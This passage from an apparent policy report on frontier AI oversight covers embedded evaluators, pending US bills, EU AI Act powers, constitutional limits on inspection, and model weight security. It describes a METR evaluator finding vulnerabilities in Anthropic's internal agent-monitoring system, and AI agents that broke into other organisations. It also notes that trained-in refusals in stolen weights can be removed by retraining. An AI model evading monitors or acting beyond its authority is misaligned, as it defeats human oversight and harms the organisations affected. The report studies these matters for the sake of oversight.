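| Right to see | The same access as plant employees | All the bank's affairs, with officers under oath | Declared sites and material, and more places if the country has agreed |
| Power to order changes | The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence | The regulator can order a bank to stop a practice | None, but the agency can report a country to the UN Security Council |
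| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act and 10 C.F.R. § 50.70 | 12 U.S.C. § 481 and related banking laws | Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement with each country |
| Typical numbers | At least two per site | Dozens at a very large bank | A few hundred for more than 1,000 facilities |

A nuclear plant has to give resident inspectors a free office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors can't order a shutdown themselves, but they report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can.

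Even a large team of inspectors can look in the wrong place. In 2012 about 110 federal staff worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the New York Times reported at the time, but regulators had put none of them in the unit whose trades lost about $6 billion that year. Regulators may also see a problem and fail to use their powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

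The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but its inspection rights depend on each country's continued cooperation. When North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, the agency could do little except report the matter to the Security Council.

Nuclear inspectors can also compare a plant with a licence that describes in detail how it should be built and run. Nobody has written an equivalent for a frontier developer, whose systems change every week, so AI inspectors would at first have to rely on the company's own safety framework and their own judgement.

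### Embedded assessments and the two pilots

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) describes how independent evaluators could work inside a developer. In an embedded assessment, they get employee-like access to the company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They can follow an alarm from the monitoring software to the person who should have reviewed it, which an evaluator with only an interface to the model can't do. Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

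METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company's own engineers had missed. The assessment can't show how many vulnerabilities remained in the rest of the system.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the second assessment in July and August. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents behind the Hugging Face breach. They could not run the main model and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

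Charnock and colleagues organise their proposal around seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what the agents can do, alignment of the models | All three at a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The access that employees doing similar work have, with reasons for any refusal |
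| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should they investigate? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Terms on all four, agreed in advance |
| What should they publish? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
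| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government |

The developer could remove sensitive information from a report before publication, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Evaluators would tell readers whether the removals affected their conclusions.

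Charnock and colleagues discuss three drawbacks for companies. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, so a company could supervise them, keep them away from other projects and restrict what they take off site. They also take up staff time, though standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce this. Finally, they may uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. But finding misconduct is partly the purpose of letting them in, and outsiders have good reason to examine a company that fears what evaluators might find.

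The proposal would involve a government only after other channels had failed, and only as the practice matures. That is reasonable for a trial, but it means the government might not hear of a serious fault until everyone at the company had decided to accept it.

### Invited evaluators and state inspectors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said his company is "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues, which is not a promise.

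These evaluators could not compel a company to cooperate, though a company that cut short a visit or refused to show a set of logs might break a contract and damage its reputation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for independent audits that companies could not refuse.

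Government inspectors also have the advantage that knowingly lying to a federal official about something material is a crime. An employee who misleads METR may lose their job or cause a breach of contract, but usually risks nothing worse. For an inspector who has to rely on interviews, that difference could matter more than another week on site.

Invited evaluators have advantages over government officials. They can start without a new law, and a change of president alone would not replace them. They can also publish what they find, whereas American bank examination reports are confidential. A government that wants inspectors in 2028 should therefore encourage the companies to host evaluators now, because someone has to learn which systems are worth examining.

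### What Congress is considering

None of the federal proposals is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ over who goes into the companies and what happens if the government doesn't act.

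Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* would use private inspectors. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, would have had the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations" to assess developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This rule is clever because an inspector who keeps quiet to please a client risks their own business.

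The July text also counted any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, without the injury condition that weakens the three state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, says the Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model's development or deployment. The July text would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. The revised bill no longer does so where state law is stronger. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards, but it still relies on private verification.

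Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private organisations, but as part of a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Their claim is hard to check while the framework for the administration's reviews remains secret.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to combining all three features of inspection. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan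 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' November announcement, also mentions civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

A Senate document from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would also embed federal examiners in AI companies. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards, including protection against model theft, while a company was still building a model. Their work would be limited to national security and exclude business decisions and content moderation. The document compares them with the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons contractors' factories. It mentions enforcing standards but does not yet give anyone a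 specific power to order a change or stop a release, so it is unclear what the government could do if examiners found a problem.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, relies more on testing than on placing inspectors inside companies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit models to an Energy Department programme before putting them on the market. The two senators pressed for a vote in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation and President Trump called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax. Democrats take control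 of Congress in January 2027, though the president can still veto a bill.

Developers have a stake in who can stop a model, and a company can sincerely welcome evaluators while resisting anyone with the power to give it orders. In October, AI safety advocates objected that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic had already volunteered to host evaluators by then.

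### What the EU AI Office can already demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce its demands for information about general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

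The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses documents, access or a required measure risks the same fines as one that breaks its reporting duties.

These articles do not let officials enter a developer's offices. EU competition officials can search a company's premises, but a similar power over AI developers would achieve little while most of the relevant offices are in California. Officials have to request information instead, so they must know what to ask for. A request for "all serious incidents" might not have covered the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in May, while an evaluator who ate lunch with that team might have heard about them the same week.

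The AI Office has to protect the trade secrets it obtains, and the act does not require it to announce each request for documents, so the public record of cases does not reliably show how often officials use these powers.

### How the Fourth Amendment limits American inspectors

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm that had turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant.

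An inspector can get a warrant without suspecting a crime. The agency only has to show a judge that it chose the company under a reasonable and neutral plan, such as inspecting every large developer twice a year. It can apply without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit them clearly enough to replace a judge's supervision. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Frontier AI might pose a clear enough danger to the public to qualify, but it lacks the history of close regulation that the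 Court also considered.

*Patel* also limits demands for records. Outside closely regulated industries, the state generally cannot punish a business for refusing a demand until the business has had a chance to challenge it before a neutral decision-maker. A law on AI inspectors would need a fast procedure for these challenges, or a dispute over one set of logs could continue after the model is no longer in use.

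Stationing inspectors permanently inside a company is legally harder than sending them on a visit, because a warrant normally authorises a particular search. The most secure legal basis would be the company's consent, either in a government contract or as a condition of a licence. Nuclear operators accept inspection as part of being licensed, and the MONITOR Act's licensing system could require the same of AI developers. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would be more open to legal challenge if a developer refused to let them in.

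Hiring private inspectors would not necessarily avoid Fourth Amendment limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules had required or strongly encouraged them. A court could do the same for a verification organisation that companies are required to admit. The amendment doesn't restrict METR when a company freely invites it in.

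These limits are worth having, even though they inconvenience a conscientious agency. An administration that could send inspectors into any company at any time, for any reason, would have another way to punish a developer in a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

### A dispute two days before release

Suppose evaluators find, two days before a model's planned release, that its safeguard against biological misuse fails for a whole class of requests. The company replies that the test was unrealistic and intends to release the model on schedule.

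| Arrangement | Who could stop the release | What would probably happen by Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluators | Only the company | A senior employee and perhaps the board hear the concern, but the public report may be months away |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No official directly | The release goes ahead, and a state might sue later if the company broke its own framework |
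| EU AI Act | The Commission, for the European market | The release probably goes ahead, with a restriction or recall possible later |
| Senate framework | Nobody the document identifies | Examiners warn their superiors, who may have to rely on persuasion |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | The result depends on how quickly the private organisation raises the alarm |
| MONITOR Act | The licensing authority | The model stays unreleased unless the company already has approval |
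| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | Evaluators can alert the department the same day, and it decides whether to block the release |

The important difference is that when officials can't decide, a model stays off the market if the company needs their approval, but can be released if the government has to issue an order to stop it.

Officials with the power to act may still give way, as they did over the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected that parts of the reactor's lid were cracking and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring, and they settled on mid-February. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure.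 The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had influenced the decision to wait.

The NRC had two resident inspectors at that plant and full legal power over it, but it lacked certainty. AI officials will rarely be certain two days before a release either. They would need a power they could use while still unsure, such as a ten-day pause during which a second team repeats the disputed test. Similarly, in banking law, a regulator's temporary order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to suspend it.

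If officials paused a release by mistake, the company would lose ten days of sales and perhaps some ground to a competitor. Allowing a release by mistake could be much worse, especially for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. The company can switch off access to a closed model, so officials could accept more risk with one. Officials should also ask what the model is doing inside the company during a pause, because staff could still use it and the same fault may already matter there.

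### Capture, scarce experts, delay and leaks

Inspectors who work with a company's engineers for years may come to think like them. A 2009 review of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. The NRC limits this risk by moving resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. Seven years would be far too long in AI, but rotating inspectors every few months would lose most of what they had learned. A stay of about two years, followed by a waiting period before the inspector could work for the company, seems a reasonable compromise. A separate team with no working relationships at the company should also review the inspectors' conclusions.

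The shortage of experts is more serious. A markup of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that compulsory testing can be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. But the markup counts only about five frontier labs. Two inspectors at each would be ten people, and 20 at each would be 100, fewer than regulators once had at JPMorgan alone. That number is manageable, though the government would be competing for these people with the companies they would inspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring powers and competitive pay. Even then, officials will probably need to borrow specialists from several evaluation organisations, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for embedded teams.

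Inspection can slow a company down, particularly under a rule like the SAFE AI Act's, which requires tests before internal use. Nobody could fully test every checkpoint before an engineer tried it, so such a rule would have to specify which changes require full testing, such as a large gain in capability or new access to sensitive systems. But embedded inspectors might save time at the end. If they had watched the biological safeguard being developed over three months, they would have had a better chance of finding the fault before the final Tuesday.

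Each inspector is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail. Vetting inspectors and keeping their notes and data on site both help, but the best protection is to give them only the access their task requires. Most need to run a model, read its logs and question the staff, but very few need to be able to copy its weights.

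## Why model weights are treated as the thing to protect

A developer can withdraw almost any access it gives to an inspector, a customer or an employee by closing an account, changing a password or ending a contract, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights. This is the main reason security plans for frontier AI concentrate on the weights, although a developer has many other secrets.

### The argument, premise by premise

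A model's weights are the product of expensive training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, and budgets have grown considerably since. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes access to the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is about right for someone who wants to use the model but overstated for someone who wants to build the next one, because the company that trained the model also knows which experiments failed, and the weights contain little of that information.

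Someone who steals a model's weights and has enough hardware gets full use of the model. The developer can log customers' requests, block some of them and ban the worst users, but a thief's requests never reach it. A group planning an attack could use a stolen model for months without the developer seeing any of its requests.

The thief can also remove the safeguards. Some are filters that run alongside the model, which the thief need not install. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, which a little more training can undo. Bengio and colleagues describe both problems in open-weight models and expect stolen models to pose similar risks. They mention a partial remedy, leaving harmful material out of the training data. By their account, this can resist later tampering ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. It does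 little to prevent misuse for hacking, because developers want their models to understand software flaws well enough to fix them.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. If the thief posts the file online, hosting sites can delete it, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can post it again. If the developer later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, the developer can fix only its own version.

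Finally, theft of the weights undoes other measures to control a model. Anthropic decided not to release its Model 2 and put extra safeguards on Fable 5, but neither decision would bind someone with a copy of the weights. The same is true of government restrictions. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), but someone who had stolen the weights could have kept using them.

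Theft can also eliminate a lead that would have given a company time to be cautious. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend three of those months testing a new model. If the rival steals the model, the lead is gone, and the developer would be under strong pressure to cut the tests short because each further week of testing may put it behind. People who want developers to slow down therefore have as much reason to care about security as people who want their own country to win.

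### Why RAND chose weights over code and data

RAND's 2024 study concentrated on weights for reasons of both risk and feasibility. The weights combine everything expensive that goes into a model, and a thief could use them almost at once. They are also easier to protect than the architecture or training data. Any engineer who knows a model's architecture can remember it after leaving the company, whereas few people need to read the weights in full. Developers often scrape training data from public websites or buy it from brokers, so they can't keep others from collecting much the same data.

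The size of the weight file makes theft easier to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that a language model's servers do predictable work and send out text, so a defender knows roughly what normal traffic looks like. The attacker's main advantage is the enormous number of requests a popular model handles each day, all of which use the weights. Size also protects the weights less than it appears to, because a thief can compress the file, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) explains.

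Model weights are a sensible place for a security team to start because they are both very valuable and possible to defend. RAND may have chosen them partly because they are the easiest asset to guard, which doesn't make them the most important. It said that the secrecy of code and data also matters, as does protection against tampering, but left these outside its study.

### Four ways to take something from a developer

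News reports often describe several different acts as "stealing a model". They call for different defences:

| Act | What the taker gets | What it costs the taker | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model, including abilities the developer withholds, for as long as they like | A break-in or a corrupt insider, then hardware to run it | Few copies, few people with access, and limits on data leaving the servers |
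| Distillation | A model of their own that imitates some of the original's abilities | Very large numbers of queries, and training the imitation | Finding and blocking the accounts, and making the answers less useful for training |
| Theft of algorithmic insights | Knowledge of how to train better models | Sometimes only a conversation, then the chips, data and staff to apply it | Dividing knowledge between teams, and careful handling of staff and documents |
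| Unauthorised use | Answers, until the developer notices | A stolen password, a false identity or a trick that gets past the safeguards | Identity checks, monitoring and cutting off access |

Stolen weights are harder to contain than a stolen login, though both can lead to serious harm. Someone who steals a login for a restricted hacking model could use it to break into a hospital within two days. The developer can then cancel the login and read what the intruder asked the model, which may help the hospital. If the intruder had taken the weights, the developer could do neither.

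### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

Training a model on a leading system's answers is much cheaper than starting from nothing. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, whereas developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The buyer still needs a decent model to train on those answers, and the chips to train it.

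OpenAI and Anthropic both said early in 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same accusation in a memo describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as ASIS reported in *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan to stop distillation would worry Chinese laboratories.

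On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a more detailed account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They said the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

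The agencies concluded that distillation is the core of these companies' development. The public evidence for that is thin. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the American models and the abilities copied from them, but no logs or account records that an outsider could check. Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But two of the 12 came out after that period, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The first versions of V3 and R1 had come out by January 2025. Later versions might explain part of the discrepancy. It doesn't show that the accusation is false, but it is a reason not to take the details on trust.

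DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of its training data. That is too little to have supplied most of what such a model knows, but it could have supplied much of its skill at reasoning or programming, because a fairly small number of good worked examples improves those skills a lot in post-training.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), it called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and objected to the regional restrictions in American companies' terms of use. It threatened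 countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, but also offered talks. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but its reply doesn't address the use of disguised accounts to get round a ban. That is different from training on a model that its developer has published for others to build on. The ministry's first response, in July, had the same weakness. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone distils.

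Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from its own architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, sees further support in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without distillation, but not very strong evidence, since the new defences may not stop all distillation and Moonshot could have used answers it collected earlier.

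The agencies recommended three defences. Developers should look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their maximum allowance. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. They should also share information with cloud providers and resellers, because each sees only part of a campaign. Altering answers is the most troubling of these, because a legitimate customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers and might never find out.

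Distillation and weight theft require separate defenses. Distillation can copy only what a model shows its users, so it can't copy an unreleased model or abilities that safeguards successfully block. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including the blocked ones, whether or not the model has been released.

### Algorithmic insights

A rival might prefer to learn how a developer trains its models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined this threat for RAND in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They define algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern pretraining, such as a better architecture or a new way to clean data. Others concern post-training, and still others help a finished model run faster and give better answers.

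These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of insights could use about 3.5×10^25 operations to train a model that would otherwise have taken 10^26.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to apply stolen insights. Insights, however, keep their value across several generations of models. A new training method could therefore be worth more than any one model to a state that already has good laboratories, though a criminal group could do little with it except sell it.

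Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways for an adversary to obtain insights. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights, but six are new. Five of the new ones are possible because people can see, hear and remember an insight. An adversary can draw it out of an employee in conversation, hire or approach former staff, watch or listen from outside the building, do the same from inside, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is to poison training data so that a model collects and leaks the secrets.

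Insights are harder to guard than weights. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a company can't put them all on one secure server. The most valuable insights may also be the smallest. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Many staff also need to know a technique to use it. Several kinds of attack, such as exploiting exposed passwords or careless former employees, are feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

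Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the problem "not intractable". Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A company can start informally by sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Stricter versions give each project its own encrypted storage and list of authorised people. Basic measures, such as encrypting laptops and closing the accounts of people who leave, cost little, and many developers may already take them. The strictest measures would restrict researchers' travel and keep them from discussing their work with colleagues, which could slow the company's research.

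These findings rest on the judgement of 20 experts, not on measurements of how often each attack succeeds. The experts disagreed about the value of costly physical protection but agreed that people are the main weakness, which seems right for information an engineer can explain in conversation.

Weights need protection even when insights are protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as the foundation, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

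### Open-weight models and the value of a short lead

A common objection is that a thief gains little when anyone can download a model almost as good. The AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months in the first part of 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", but the advantage over the best open-weight developers now looks more like months.

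Open-weight models are also dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October finding that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Protecting a closed model's weights achieves little if criminals can download a model like GLM 5.3 that is about as capable.

The objection is sound for models that open-weight developers have already matched. But the three-month figure compares open models with closed models that the public can use, and a thief could steal one that hasn't been released. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company put a model of that class on general sale in June. Someone who stole it in February would have had a model of that class more than three months before ordinary customers. If an open-weight equivalent came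 93 days after the June release, the thief's lead over users of open models would have been more than six months.

Overall scores may also understate the gap in the abilities that matter most here. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers can't practise on. An open-weight developer can also weaken a dangerous skill before publishing a model, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A determined user might train some of that ability back, but a thief inside a closed developer could take a version that nobody had weakened.

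The value of a three- or six-month lead depends on what defenders can do with the time. A company that has found thousands of software flaws with an unreleased model can use three months to get many of them fixed. If a hostile intelligence service has the same model from the first day, it can look for the same flaws before they are fixed. The case for guarding a particular model's weights therefore weakens over time, and once a developer publishes them, guarding its own copies is pointless, as RAND noted.

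### Scarce chips

Stolen weights are useful even to a thief with few advanced chips, which are scarce and which American export controls keep from China. A shortage of chips mainly limits how much the thief can do with the model. According to Maier, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, so 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold them, and two eight-chip servers could run the model. A rich criminal group could buy or rent those servers. Meta's smaller Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers.

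Running thousands of copies at once would need far more hardware, which puts some uses beyond most thieves, though a large state could manage it even with restricted chip supplies. Theft would especially help a country short of chips, because it could skip the training run and use all its chips to run the model. Export controls and weight security work best together, because restricting chips achieves less if the models trained on them are easy to steal.

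### The record of theft and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known incidents of summer 2026 involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models breaking into other organisations, rather than theft of weights.

The lack of publicly known thefts is some reassurance, but mainly about thieves whose crimes would become public. A gang that stole a leading model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, and people would hear of it. A spy agency would keep quiet. The developer might not notice the theft, because copying a model leaves the original file in place. If it did notice, the state reporting laws would not require it to tell officials unless the theft had led to injury or death.

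Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

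In both leaks, the companies had already handed out the files, so the leaks are little evidence of how well a developer's servers would resist an attack. They do show that a company cannot recall a leaked copy, and that its partners can be as much of a risk as hackers. Neither leak did much obvious harm. The models were too weak to be very dangerous, and Meta later let anyone download LLaMA's successor. It would be a mistake to expect a leak of Mythos 5 to do as little harm.

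### Which models most need protection

The argument for protecting weights is strongest for unreleased models with abilities the public can't yet access, but the kind of ability affects who could exploit a theft.

Many people could do harm with a model that is very good at hacking. A thief running only a few copies can do damage within days, before other developers catch up or software companies fix the flaws. For biological weapons, losing the safeguards matters more than losing the developer's lead over its competitors. Someone trying to make a pathogen might need answers to a few hundred questions, which takes little computing power. They would have to get every question past the filters on a developer's interface, but with the weights they could remove the refusals once and ask whatever they liked. They would still need materials and laboratory skill.

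A stolen model that can automate AI research would be most useful to a state or a large company, since research also requires chips for experiments. Such a thief's lead might last longer than six months, because the model could help build its own successor and rediscover many of the algorithmic insights that the developer had kept from leaking. A developer that carefully divides its research between teams but guards this model poorly could lose both the model and those insights.

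An older chatbot that open-weight models have overtaken needs only ordinary commercial security. Developers can't always tell in advance whether a new model will need more than that. Anthropic, for example, did not know how risky Mythos Preview was when its staff first used it. It is therefore safer to guard every new frontier model strictly from the first useful checkpoint, and to relax the protection once tests show that the model can do little that freely downloadable models can't.

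## Security levels and what the highest one requires

The security a new model needs depends on who might try to steal it. In its 2024 study, RAND sorted possible attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

| Class | Typical attacker | What one operation can draw on, roughly |
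|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person with their own hacking tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
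| OC5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access that the state has built up over decades |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. A leading agency can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 depends largely on how badly a state wants its model. The budgets also understate what states can do, because they cover only spending on a single operation. An agency that has already found a flaw in a common web browser, for example, can reuse it at little extra cost.

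RAND worded SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attacker, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### How 32 experts rated the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and the experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

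| Category | Vectors | How far the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Mostly agreed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Mostly agreed |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Mostly agreed |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Mostly agreed |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Agreed that they were unsure |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Disagreed widely |
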